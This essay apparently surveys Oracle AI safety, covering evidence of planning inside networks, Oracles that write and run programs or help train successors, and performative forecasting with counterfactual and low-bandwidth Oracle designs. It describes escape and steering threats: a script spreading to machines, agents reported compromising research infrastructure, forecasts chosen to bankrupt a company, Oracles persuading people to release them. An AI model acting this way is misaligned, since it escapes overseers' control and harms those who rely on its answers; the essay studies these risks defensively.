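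The look-ahead still worked in these puzzles. Probes predicted the third move's landing square with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in puzzles the network solved, and patching and ablation gave patterns similar to those Jenner and colleagues had found. However, 87% of the correct solutions involved a sacrifice. The network usually replaced the correct move with a quiet one, and its later layers increasingly favoured safe play.

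Sandmann and colleagues tested this explanation by steering, which adds a chosen pattern to a network's activations. Their pattern made the network give less weight to the opponent's threats, and the network then solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had previously got wrong in this way. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it solved 519 more but failed 129 that it had solved before. The preference for safety is evidently a large part of the explanation, though the researchers did not work out exactly how the network implements it.

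The network has a second output, which estimates who will win. In 97% of the puzzles where the correct move was lost, this estimate was better after the correct move than after the move the network chose, so a program that compared the two moves by this estimate would have picked the correct one. The single forward pass therefore doesn't reliably choose moves by the network's own estimates of the resulting positions.

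The training objective doesn't explain the mistakes either. When the researchers ran the engine's original training search on these puzzles, it put an average of 93.1% of its weight on the correct move. The network had presumably learned that safe moves are usually good and applied this in positions where they weren't. What the network does here differs from what it was trained to do, but this gives no reason to think that it has a goal of playing safely. It does show that finding a planning mechanism inside an Oracle would not be enough to predict its answers.

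### Choosing a path in Sokoban

The clearest example of a network that compares options comes from Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares. The player can't pull, so a box pushed into a corner stays there. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) examines a network that learned the game by reinforcement learning, without being given a planning algorithm. Earlier researchers had suspected that the network planned, partly because it solved more levels when given extra time to compute before its first move.

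The network is recurrent, and part of the state it carries from one move to the next is a set of grids with one number for each square of the board. Each grid stands for a direction. A high number in a "right" grid means that if a box reaches that square, the network will push it right. If the network plans to push a box down twice and then right twice, two squares have high numbers in a "down" grid and the next two have high numbers in a "right" grid. The researchers could read these plans from the grids without a probe.

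To check that the network used the plan grids, the researchers repeatedly erased what it had stored in them, so that it had to rely on the current picture of the board. The share of levels it solved fell by 57.6%. Erasing the other grids reduced the share by only 10.5%. There are more plan grids than other grids, but erasing an equal number of plan grids, chosen at random, still reduced the share by 41.3%. When the researchers rewrote the numbers for box movements, the network switched to the move they had chosen in 86.3% of tests.

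The researchers then worked out how the weights construct a plan. Some weights start short pieces of path next to the boxes and targets. Others extend these pieces one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Walls produce negative numbers, which spread back along a blocked path and erase it.

Sometimes two good paths remain, such as pushing a box down and then right, or right and then down. At the square where the paths divide, each direction's activity suppresses the other's, and the slightly stronger one takes over within a few steps. When the researchers cut the connections between the "down" and "right" grids, both paths stayed active. They found the same mechanisms in four other networks trained from different random starting weights.

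The researchers understood these mechanisms well enough to improve the network by hand. It had trained only on 10 by 10 boards, and its plans tended to fade over longer distances. They scaled up the path-extending weights by a factor of 1.4, which let the network solve a 40 by 40 level. This is good evidence that the network uses a general method of building plans rather than memorised solutions.

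Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that agentic mesa-optimisers exist, and contrast their network with the transformers that fit rules to examples, which they do not regard as agentic. The network represents several possible paths, discards those that fail and keeps one, so it stores a plan and compares options. It is less clear that it has the explicitly represented objective that Hubinger and colleagues require. Taufeeque and colleagues regard the numbers in the grids as something like a value for each move. But these numbers don't reflect the length of a path, even though training deducted 0.1 from the reward for every step. The network usually chooses short paths because they connect a box to a target sooner, and the researchers exploited this to make it choose the longer of two paths.

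The Sokoban network's criterion concerns only the game, but the game board is its whole environment. It chooses moves for their effects on that board, so it is an agent in a very small world. It learned to do this from rewards for the results of its own moves. An Oracle that learns only to predict existing data gets no such feedback, so the Sokoban result is weaker evidence about that kind of Oracle than about one whose developers reward it for what happens after it answers.

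### Preparing for a rhyme

A language model's best choice of token may depend on what comes later. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic studied how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets. *What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) describes the study's main example, in which the model received the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

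The Anthropic researchers had trained a second network to break the model's activations down into features, which are patterns that tend to occur with a particular concept. They found features for "rabbit" at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. When they suppressed these features, the model often ended the line with "habit" instead, and it also changed the words earlier in the line, as in "His hunger was a powerful habit". They could also insert a feature for "green" and get a line that ended in "green", although it didn't rhyme.

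This is a stored plan that affects the words leading up to its goal. The switch to "habit" suggests the model had more than one ending available, but the experiment didn't show it scoring them against each other. Maar and colleagues point out that the evidence consisted of a few examples from a model that outsiders can't inspect.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) proposed a stricter test for hidden plans. An internal representation of a later word must cause the model to write that word (forward planning) and to write something beforehand that makes the word fit (backward planning). Reading a future word with a probe is not enough. If a model always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, a probe could probably predict many of its future tokens, but the model doesn't need a plan.

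The test covered five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. In one task, the models had to continue "Someone who handles financial records is". The best answer is "an accountant", so a model has to anticipate the noun to choose between "a" and "an". The two smallest models always chose "a". The largest chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that required it, and the models in between improved steadily with size.

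In the 14-billion-parameter model, features for "accountant" were active before it chose between "a" and "an". Setting such features to zero made the model less likely to write "an" where it had been right. Multiplying them by five greatly improved its performance where it had been wrong. Neither change had much effect when the right article was "a", presumably because the model chooses "a" by default. Some smaller models that usually failed also had these features, so the mechanism seems to appear before it works reliably.

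The results for couplets were weaker. At the end of the first line, Hanna and Ameisen suppressed the features for the original rhyme and strengthened those for a different one. The larger models then ended the second line with the new rhyme about 40% of the time, and also changed some of the words before it. To test whether those changes helped produce the new rhyme, the researchers removed the last word from the original and changed versions of the second line, and had the model complete each one while they kept steering it towards the new rhyme. It produced that rhyme about equally often from both, so the changed words had not made it more likely.

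The models appeared to write most of the second line with little planning. Near the end, they attended back to the end of the first line and retrieved the sound for the rhyme. In a few couplets, features for a specific word became active slightly earlier, for example before the phrase "in the night", but this planning covered only a short phrase.

Maar and colleagues reached a more positive conclusion with simpler methods. They tested 23 open models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. For each pair of rhymes, they subtracted the average activations for first lines with one rhyme from those for first lines with the other, then added the difference at a single token near the end of a new first line. The models usually switched to the new rhyme about as reliably as they normally rhymed. The words before the rhyme changed too. When steered towards rhymes with "night", one model changed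 its second line from "Soaring above where true joy will sing" to "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

In another test, Maar and colleagues took the second line of a couplet, removed its last word and asked the model to complete the line without seeing the first. Every model produced the original rhyme more often than chance. Maar and colleagues concluded that even models with 1 billion parameters plan.

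The two studies disagree partly because beating chance in this test is easier than meeting Hanna and Ameisen's condition for backward planning. A shared subject could also explain some of the effect, since a first line that ends in "night" may lead to a second line about darkness, which may well end in "light" even if the model never prepared for a rhyme. Steering results may not show planning either, because the last word of the first line contains the rhyme, and changing its activations may only change what the model later retrieves from that word.

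Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, separated these possibilities by patching two different tokens. One was the last word of the first line, and the other was the line break after it. A line break has no sound of its own, so if the model relies on rhyme information stored there, it must have moved the information there before starting the second line. Ma and Rui copied activations from a prompt with a different rhyme and counted how often the model switched to that rhyme. These are their results for four of the larger models when they patched every layer at once:

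| Model | Switches after patching the last word | Switches after patching the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3 70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Of the 14 models that Ma and Rui tested, only Gemma-3-27B relied on the line break. In its early layers, the information that mattered was at the last word, and around layer 30 it moved to the line break. Five attention heads accounted for about 90% of the effect of patching the line break at the best single layer. The test used only five pairs of prompts, with 20 completions for each, so the exact percentages are uncertain. But the difference between Gemma-3-27B and the others is far too large to be noise.

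Probes alone would have been misleading, because they found information about the coming rhyme at the line break in the largest model of each family, including the two that made almost no use of it. Ma and Rui's results also suggest that most of the models Maar and colleagues steered relied on a word already in the text, not on a stored plan for the next line. Size alone doesn't explain the exception, since the 70-billion-parameter Llama model showed no sign of the same mechanism.

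In all these studies, the model prepares for a feature of its own text, such as a sound or a noun. None of them found a model comparing possible lines by how a reader would react, but none of the tasks called for this. The studies are evidence that fixed-weight language models can sometimes store a short plan, but they don't show what a model would do if its training rewarded effects on readers.

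Hanna and Ameisen suggest a reason why planning in language models is still limited. In ordinary next-word training, the model's predictions don't affect the text that follows. If it predicts "a" when the training text says "an accountant", it still receives "an" before predicting the noun, so training penalises it little for failing to prepare. In reinforcement learning, a model has to continue from its own words and may get a lower reward if they are hard to continue well. This kind of training may therefore encourage more planning.

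They also found that the models used different mechanisms for different tasks. A model might anticipate the word "accountant" when choosing between "a" and "an" but not anticipate a rhyme, perhaps because the right article matters more often in training. An inspector who found no hidden planning in one task therefore could not assume there was none in others.

The couplet experiments measure what a model does without writing out a plan. A model that can barely plan to the end of a line this way may still plan a long project in writing, by listing several approaches and choosing one.

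## What follows if a system that cannot rewrite itself can write other programs?

A model with fixed weights can write a program to do some of its planning. In 2012 Yudkowsky used the Rubik's Cube to argue that a very capable Oracle would have to do this. The cube has about 43 quintillion positions, and nobody can tell the length of the shortest solution just by looking at a position. According to *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, it took 15 years to prove that some position needs at least 20 moves, and another 15 to produce a program that could solve any position in 20 or fewer. The brain's native planning cannot find such solutions, so people studied the puzzle's structure, invented an algorithm and ran it on a cluster of computers.

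The argument goes as follows:

1. People solve some problems only by inventing a new method and having a machine carry it out.
2. An Oracle that produced better plans than people for problems of every kind would have to be able to do the same, which means doing original research and writing code.
3. People do this without rewriting their brains, so an Oracle could do it without rewriting itself.

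The second step is the weakest. The chess network described earlier plays better than nearly all humans in a single forward pass and never writes a program. A network trained on enough cubes might learn to solve them similarly. That only works for problems its developers thought to train it on, though, and people want an Oracle for new problems. Current models also write programs constantly, whether or not they have to.

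The third step depends on what counts as part of the system. Suppose an Oracle writes a cube solver. Its weights haven't changed, and if someone deletes the solver, the Oracle is no better at cubes than before, so it hasn't modified itself in any useful sense. But if it runs the solver whenever a user asks about a cube, its answers depend on code that didn't exist when the developers tested the Oracle.

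A program written by an Oracle may be able to modify the Oracle itself. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of open problems in the theory of agents, points out that real agents are physical systems made of modifiable parts, unlike the agents in traditional models, which act on their environment from outside. An Oracle's weights are stored in a file, and a program with permission to write to that file could replace them, even if the Oracle's own code contains no instruction for doing so. Safety therefore depends less on whether writing a program counts as self-modification than on who runs the program and what it can access.

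### A program shown to a person

If the Oracle only displays its program, the program does nothing until somebody runs it. As with the travel plan that Karnofsky's tool displays, the reader can reject the program, but they have to notice that something is wrong with it.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom warned that a powerful search for something that meets a stated criterion may return a solution nobody intended. In one experiment he described, an evolutionary algorithm had to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regularly repeating signal, without using a capacitor. The researchers at first concluded that the winning circuit couldn't work. The tracks on its circuit board were acting as an aerial, picking up signals from computers elsewhere in the laboratory, which the circuit then amplified. The researchers had scored the output signal, and this was one way of producing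 it, so the result required no intent to deceive. Bostrom added that a sufficiently sophisticated search might also begin to plan its own work, for example by looking for more computing power.

*Yet another safe oracle AI proposal*, a post on LessWrong, proposes restricting an Oracle to questions whose answers people can check without understanding how the system found them. For each question, someone writes a short program that scores any proposed answer. One example asks for a selection from the numbers 4, 5, −3, −5, −6 and 9 that adds up to zero. If the Oracle returns 4, 5, −3 and −6, the scorer only has to add them up.

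The same Oracle would also write software to order, which is harder to check. The proposal considers whether a program might meet its specification but contain a "bug" that breaks into other computers and connects them to the Oracle. It calls this very unlikely because the Oracle may replace its own problem-solving code only with code that immediately scores better on a fixed set of sample problems. A change that would help only later is rejected. The system modifies itself all the time, so the case for safety here depends on how it selects changes. This makes a deliberate plot less likely, but it wouldn't have prevented anything like the oscillator, which didn't require a plot.

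### The paperclip script

*Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*, a 2022 essay, describes a hypothetical Oracle that should be about as safe as possible. It is a language model with no goals of its own and no memory between uses, and each forward pass is equivalent to roughly ten seconds of thought. A user asks for the best way to get lots of paperclips by tomorrow, and the model suggests buying them online. When the user asks for a better way, the model writes a short script that prompts a language model for a list of ideas, prompts it again for code to carry out each idea, and runs whatever code it returns.

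The script is a crude agent with a stated goal. The model wrote it because it was good at producing effective answers, not because it wanted to become an agent. A program that tries many ideas at once is an effective way to get paperclips.

In the story, the user reads the script and decides not to run it. The essay then considers what might have happened if the user had run it. The script might have crashed. (As printed, it misspells one of its variables, so it would have requested code to implement a blank suggestion.) It might have placed a dozen unwanted orders. In the worst case, one of the model's answers adds a way for the programs to share information, later answers improve on this, and the programs spread to every machine for which the user's command history contains a login. Only the programs around the model improve during this process, while the model stays the same.

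The essay concludes that the danger comes from the quality of the answers, and that agents are only the most accessible way to do great harm. If the user forbids the model to call itself, the script it writes can call a different model. If the user asks only for advice on running a paperclip factory, the advice might include a technology that could kill everyone.

A commenter on the Alignment Forum objected that the essay treats agency and optimisation power as independent, which the commenter called "clearly false" on any reasonable definitions. The objection has some merit, because a system that reliably hits difficult targets in unfamiliar conditions has to do much of what an agent does. But the story depends only on the weaker claim that a system can describe an agent without being one. That claim is true, since a robotics textbook does the same.

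The essay's story gives only limited support to its forecast that every sufficiently capable model will end up killing people through agents. The runaway version requires a user who runs code without reading it and gives it access to a whole cluster, and then a long series of lucky improvements. The essay also concedes to supporters of Oracles that an intelligent agent that wanted the user to run the script would have been much harder to refuse.

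### A program run before the answer appears

Most developers no longer wait for a person to run the code. A current coding agent writes a program, runs it, reads the result, revises the program and then answers.

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, turns this into a systematic search. An engineer supplies a starting program and an evaluator, a second program that runs and scores each candidate. AlphaEvolve picks some earlier candidates from a database and puts them, with their scores, into a prompt for one of Google's Gemini models. The model proposes changes to the code. The evaluator scores each new version, and the good ones go into the database for later prompts. The search can accumulate improvements for days without changing the model's weights.

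AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 by 4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications of individual numbers. The ordinary method uses 64. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 by 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Treating a 4 by 4 matrix as four 2 by 2 blocks and applying his method twice takes 7 × 7 = 49. AlphaEvolve also found a scheduling rule that recovers about 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources.

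Anthropic gives each new version of its model Claude a similar task, which is to make code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports an average speed-up of about 3 times for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and about 52 times for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach a speed-up of 4 times.

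The program has already run by the time anyone reads its answer. If it sent e-mails or deleted files while running, rejecting the answer won't undo that. A search also has to run the candidate programs it later discards. One commenter on the checkable Oracle complained that its plan for creating a friendly AI amounted to building a billion AIs and keeping the best one, in the hope that none of the bad ones escaped during testing.

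The proposal's remedy was to disconnect the machine from the internet until it had an answer. OpenAI's experience suggests that this kind of containment takes real effort. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026), the company discovered in July 2026 that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It temporarily shut down the service that ran their programs during training, then restored it with much tighter restrictions. These agents did far more than answer questions, but an Oracle that runs its own code while working out an answer would need the same kind of containment.

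### A program that builds a successor

AlphaEvolve also achieved a 23% speedup in one of the calculations used to train Gemini. This cut total training time by about 1%, so a model with fixed weights slightly improved the process that produces its successors.

If this continues, a series of systems could improve greatly without any of them rewriting itself. Each version would keep its weights fixed and help write the training code for the next. No version would break a rule against self-modification. Inspectors who examined one version's weights would learn little about the next version, which would have different weights and might have learned different goals.

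How far this has gone is partly a matter of measurement. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates how often the company's agents finish research tasks without help. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives these figures:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

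Researchers also changed which tasks they delegated over this period, so better choices of task may explain part of the rise. Success also varies a lot by type of work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software*, reports a 79% success rate for checking on training runs but a 75% failure rate for complex code of the kind used to run finished models.

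A success rate of 46% still leaves people with plenty to do. If a project needed five such tasks in a row, and success on one didn't affect the others, agents would complete only 0.46⁵, or about 2%, of projects unaided. Agents can retry, though, and people can step in. OpenAI's September report found that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention. People still set the research priorities and decided which systems to scale up or release.

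AI systems may soon take over from people the work of coming up with ideas. The OpenAI staff interviewed for the November report credited humans with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed, but said that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra, according to The Rundown AI. An earlier Anthropic experiment also points this way. Anthropic asked a team of Claude agents how a weaker model could reliably supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% meant doing no better than the weak supervisor alone, and 100% meant doing as well as a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached 23% in about a week. The agents reached 97% after 800 hours of combined work, which cost roughly $18,000. But humans had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

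Anthropic says that AI cannot yet design its own successor without people, and OpenAI says it doesn't yet know how to get safely to full self-improvement. So for now, people still choose, review and approve the work when AI helps build a successor, and an Oracle's builders could insist on keeping them in that role. That gets harder as models write more of the code. By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic added to its codebase, and the company expects human review to become the bottleneck.

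### Checking the answer with a proof

Yudkowsky worried that users would have to take an Oracle's answers on faith. For some answers, the system can now supply a formal proof, and a simple program called a proof checker can confirm that every step follows from the ones before. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that it then doesn't matter if a language model writes nonsense, because the checker will reject it and make the model try again. The user has to trust the checker, which is small, but doesn't need to know how the model works or what its goals are.

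The method now works on a very large scale. In September 2026, Claude produced the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, in 11 days. The proof is 13 million lines long, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), but nobody needs to read them all to know that the theorem holds.

Proofs can also cover software. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), researchers at Anthropic and its partner Theorem describe how Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. They started from fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of semi-random inputs to see whether it crashes. Fuzzing can only sample the possible inputs. There are 2⁸⁰ inputs of ten bytes, and a computer that tried a billion per second would need about 38 million years to test them all. A proof can cover every input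 at once. For example, if a program always checks that a position lies inside a list before reading from that position, no input can make it read outside the list.

The team turned the tests into formal statements, and Claude proved that the compiled programs would finish without crashing on any input under 64 megabytes. The proofs were about 180 million lines long. In the process, Claude found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. OpenNET (2026), a Russian technology news site, reports hundreds of these bugs, including one in libexpat, a widely used library, that let certain inputs overflow a block of memory.

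This largely answers Yudkowsky's worry where someone can state exactly what they want, but it guarantees nothing beyond what they state. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that the guarantees cover 239 specified entry points and a simplified model of the processor and operating system. "Does not crash" is also a modest requirement. A program that ignored its input and stopped at once would meet it. So might a program that worked well but also sent a copy of every file to a stranger, unless someone had thought to rule that out.

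Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the difficult part becomes choosing the specification and the assumptions. They work for a company that sells verification, so they have an interest in saying this, but the Claude proofs support their claim. Reading the specification may also be the only time a person thinks about the program. Gavran (2026), in *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later*, observes that when AI agents write programs, people don't fully understand them.

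Fermat's Last Theorem can be stated in one line, and mathematicians agree on what it means. Specifying that a program "does not crash" takes more work, but engineers know how to do it. Nobody knows how to specify "a good plan for the economy" in a form that a proof checker could use. A critic of the checkable Oracle made this point about friendly AI, arguing that anyone with a complete specification of one would already have built it. The proposal's author replied that people can know exactly what counts as success without being able to achieve it. That is true of Fermat's Last Theorem, which people could state for more than 350 years before anyone proved it. But the reply doesn't help someone who can't state what they want.

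Successor systems are even harder to verify. An Oracle could write a training program and prove that the program calculates every change to the weights correctly. The proof would hold for any network the program produced, including one that had learned to look for red things when its builders wanted it to look for doors.

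## Can a system that only makes predictions steer the world?

People act on an Oracle's forecasts even if it only outputs numbers and never a program they could run. If a bank's model predicts that a borrower will probably default, the bank charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls predictions "performative" when they change the thing they predict. Such predictions can be self-fulfilling, like the bank's, or self-defeating, as when drivers avoid a road because an app has predicted a traffic jam there.

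A system can influence the world without steering it. A thermometer outside a window influences what people wear, but it doesn't select its reading for that purpose. A forecaster steers the world if it selects a forecast because of the effects of publishing it. Whether a forecaster does this depends largely on how its developers train it.

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, used a simple model of a company that makes the differences easy to see. The company would earn 6 if nobody published a forecast. Investors and customers react to a published forecast o, so that the company earns

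profit = 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × o = 4.2 + 0.6 × o.

If the Oracle publishes a forecast of 6, the company earns 7.8. The forecast would have been correct if nobody had read it.

### Three ways to produce a forecast

Suppose the developers train the Oracle once, on records from before anyone published forecasts. It learns to predict 6 and keeps predicting 6, although the company now earns 7.8 every year. The Oracle influences the profit, but its training did not reward it for doing so.

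Suppose instead that they retrain it every year on the latest profit. The second forecast is 7.8, so the company earns 4.2 + 0.6 × 7.8 = 8.88. The third forecast is 8.88, the fourth is about 9.53, and later forecasts approach 10.5. A forecast of 10.5 comes true, because 4.2 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. Mathematicians call this a fixed point, and Perdomo and colleagues call a model that has reached one performatively stable. Each round of training fits the model to last year's profit without considering what profit a different forecast would have caused.

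In a third set-up, the Oracle compares possible forecasts and publishes the one that will be most accurate once published. The error of a forecast o will be o − (4.2 + 0.6 × o) = 0.4 × o − 4.2, which is zero when o is 10.5, so the Oracle publishes 10.5 immediately.

Retraining and choosing for accuracy lead to the same forecast here, but only because the example has a single fixed point. Suppose the company also depends on a loan. If the forecast is below 5, the bank demands its money back, and the company closes and earns exactly 0. If the forecast is 5 or more, the company earns what the formula gives, plus or minus 2 depending on luck. The example now has two fixed points, 0 and 10.5.

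| Set-up | Forecast with one fixed point | Forecast with two fixed points |
|---|---|---|
| Train once on old records | 6 | 6 |
| Retrain every year, starting from 6 | Rises to 10.5 | Rises to about 10.5 |
| Choose for accuracy after publication | 10.5 | 0 |

Only the Oracle that chooses its forecasts for accuracy selects among futures. A forecast of 10.5 always misses by 2, whereas a forecast of 0 bankrupts the company and is then exactly right. The Oracle chooses 0 because a closed company is easier to predict, which requires no ill will towards the company. Retraining can also end in bankruptcy, for instance if the first forecast is 4, but which future it reaches depends on the starting point, not on how accurate a forecast could be in each future.

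Retraining doesn't always converge. Perdomo and colleagues proved that it does if the measure of error is suitably well behaved and the world doesn't react too strongly to the predictions. In the company example, the number multiplying o has to be less than 1. If it were 1.2, the forecasts would go from 6 to 11.4 to 17.88 and keep growing.

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, showed that a penalty on large forecasts can make retraining settle even when the reaction is strong. A penalty that divides each new forecast by 1.5 would make the forecast in this example settle at 14. The company would then earn 21, so the forecast would be much too low. But if every company's profit reacts in the same way, the forecasts still rank the companies by what they would have earned without the forecasts' influence. If the reactions differ, Hardt's formulas imply that a mediocre company whose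 investors are easily excited can get a higher forecast than a better company.

Some questions have no fixed point, so every probability that a forecaster could publish is wrong. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives an example in which policymakers impose social distancing if the forecast probability of many Covid-19 infections is above one half, and distancing prevents the infections. If the forecast is one half or lower, they do nothing and infections soar.

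### What accuracy rewards

Developers who want honest forecasts usually turn to proper scoring rules. A scoring rule assigns a score to a forecast once the outcome is known. It is proper if a forecaster who can't affect the outcome expects the best score from reporting what it really believes, and strictly proper if every other report has a lower expected score. Minus the squared error is a strictly proper rule. If F is the outcome and o is the forecast, then

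expected score = −(variance of F) − (average of F − o)².

A forecaster that can't influence the outcome can only change the last term, which is best when o equals the average of F. A forecaster that can influence the outcome can also raise its score by making the outcome less variable, which is why bankruptcy led to a higher score in the company example.

A system can even lower its expected error by publishing a forecast that will not come true. Perdomo and colleagues describe a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. Suppose a forecast p makes the coin land heads with probability 0.6 + 0.2 × p. The honest forecast is 75%, because it produces a 75% chance of heads. A forecast of 83% overstates the chance of heads, which is then only 77%. But its expected squared error is 0.183, compared with 0.188 for the honest forecast, because a more biased coin is easier to predict.

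An Oracle's influence can also make two otherwise equivalent scoring rules favour different forecasts. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that 2 × o × F − o² differs from minus the squared error only by F², which doesn't change the best forecast if the Oracle cannot affect F. In the company example, the Oracle does affect F, and this alternative score is 8.4 × o + 0.2 × o². The score grows without limit as o increases, so an Oracle that chose its published forecasts to maximise it would announce the largest profit it could express.

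Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, proved that every strictly proper scoring rule has this weakness. Each rule gives a dishonest forecast a better score in some situations where exactly one forecast is honest. They also proved that, under fairly mild assumptions about how the world reacts, the best-scoring forecast is almost never honest unless it lies at an extreme such as 0% or 100%.

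Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of a newspaper whose AI forecasts the chance of a run on a bank. Readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money, and if the newspaper published a forecast of 10%, 60% or 90%, the actual chance of a run would match it. The 10% and 90% forecasts both have an expected squared error of 0.09, so this score gives the AI no reason to prefer the one under which the bank probably survives. Under the formula they use for the readers' reaction, the best-scoring forecast is that a run is certain. Publishing it makes a run about 95% likely and reduces the expected error to 0.054.

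They also simulated questions with five possible outcomes and randomly generated reactions to the forecast. The straight-line distance between the best-scoring forecast and the probabilities it brought about averaged 0.10. The simulations used simple linear reactions, so this figure is only a rough guide to how large the problem might be.

For questions with two possible outcomes, a specially designed scoring rule can bring the best-scoring forecast arbitrarily close to an honest one. But the rule has to penalise the same small error exponentially more at some probabilities than at others, which would make it hard to use in training. It still favours one end of the probability range, so if several forecasts would come true, the forecaster has a reason to prefer the highest or the lowest. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that no proper scoring rule can bring the best-scoring forecast arbitrarily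 close to an honest one when there are three or more outcomes.

They prefer to hold the outcome fixed while adjusting the forecast to match it, as retraining does. In the bank example, an AI that starts a little below 60% would drift down to 10%, and one that starts a little above would drift up to 90%. This procedure removes the reward for choosing between the two futures, but it doesn't protect the bank.

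### The counterfactual Oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke tried to remove that reward even for an Oracle that chooses its answers for their consequences. They assumed that the Oracle was arbitrarily intelligent, would get the highest possible reward by escaping, and had at least one answer that would persuade people to let it out.

In their design, chance decides whether anyone gets to read an answer. Usually the Oracle's run ends with a reward of 0, and only then do people see what it wrote. In rare cases, called erasures, nobody ever sees the answer. An automatic system waits for the outcome and rewards the Oracle by a proper scoring rule. If erasures happen 1% of the time, an Oracle forecasting the company's profit expects

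0.99 × 0 − 0.01 × (6 − o)².

In an erasure, nobody reads the forecast, so the company earns 6 whatever the forecast was. The Oracle therefore does best by answering 6. If it answered 10.5, the forecast would come true after publication, but the Oracle would get no reward for that, and in an erasure it would be wrong by 4.5. It would also get no reward for an answer that tricked readers into releasing the Oracle. In general, the Oracle reports the average outcome given that nobody reads its answer.

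They tested the training signal with 26 imaginary companies that would earn 25, 24 and so on down to 0 if no forecast was published. A small neural network with one hidden layer of 128 units was given a company's label and forecast its profit, learning only from erasures. Its error in erasures fell to zero. Its error on published forecasts did not, because a company whose forecast was published earned 1.3 times the forecast. For the most profitable company, a fully trained network would forecast 25, and the profit after publication would be 32.5. The network was far too simple to reason about its readers, so the experiment shows what a network learns from this reward but doesn't test whether a capable Oracle would be safe.

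The drawback of the design is that its answers describe a world in which the answer is never given. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that anyone who reads such an answer is no longer in that world, and knew this would happen when they asked. An investor who wants to know next year's actual profit gets the wrong number, and can correct it only by knowing how everyone else will react to the answer.

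For a warning, however, it may be right to ask what would happen if nobody heard the answer. In Boeken and colleagues' example, no published probability of many Covid-19 infections can be correct, but a counterfactual Oracle could still predict that infections will soar if nobody hears its answer, which is probably what the policymakers most need to know.

The design also limits how people can use the Oracle. An automatic system that the Oracle can't tamper with has to be able to measure the outcome. If users ask whether a medical treatment will work, somebody has to try the treatment even when the answer has been erased. The Oracle also learns slowly. With a 1% chance of erasure, it learns from about one question in a hundred.

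Users must also not respond to an erasure by asking a second Oracle the same question. If they did, and published its forecast of 6, the company would earn 7.8, and a first Oracle that foresaw this would have answered 7.8. The first Oracle's answer would again depend on a forecast that people read.

Heitzig would let the Oracle's answers influence the world but remove its choice of which answer to give. If a founder asks how likely her start-up is to succeed, and answers of 10%, 80% and 90% would each prove accurate if given, picking one is a decision about her future. Heitzig's Oracle instead reports a set of probabilities determined by a mathematical rule settled in advance. Under certain conditions, the set is the range between what would happen without an answer and the fixed point that repeated questioning would reach. Applied to the company with one fixed point, the same idea would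 give a range from 6 to 10.5. The Oracle no longer chooses, but it must estimate how people would react to many possible answers, so it needs the kind of model of its readers that could be used to manipulate them. Heitzig offers the rule to Scientist AI, a programme at the research organisation LawZero that currently leaves this choice to audited human judgement.

### The low-bandwidth Oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design lets people read every answer but restricts the Oracle to a short list of answers that they consider safe. For example, it might have to name the company whose shares will do best next week. It then gets a reward of

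(number of companies − rank of the named company) / (number of companies − 1).

An Oracle choosing among 26 companies scores 1 for naming the best performer, 0.96 for the second best and 0 for the worst. Because it can reply only with a company's name, it has little chance of persuading anyone to release it.

Restricting the Oracle to a short list of companies limits how much it can steer but doesn't remove its incentive to steer, and it can still affect which company wins. Suppose one company's shares would rise by 5% and another's by 4%, and being named by the Oracle adds 3 percentage points. Whichever of the two the Oracle names will come first, so it gets the full reward either way. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend asking questions where giving an answer doesn't change which answer is best.

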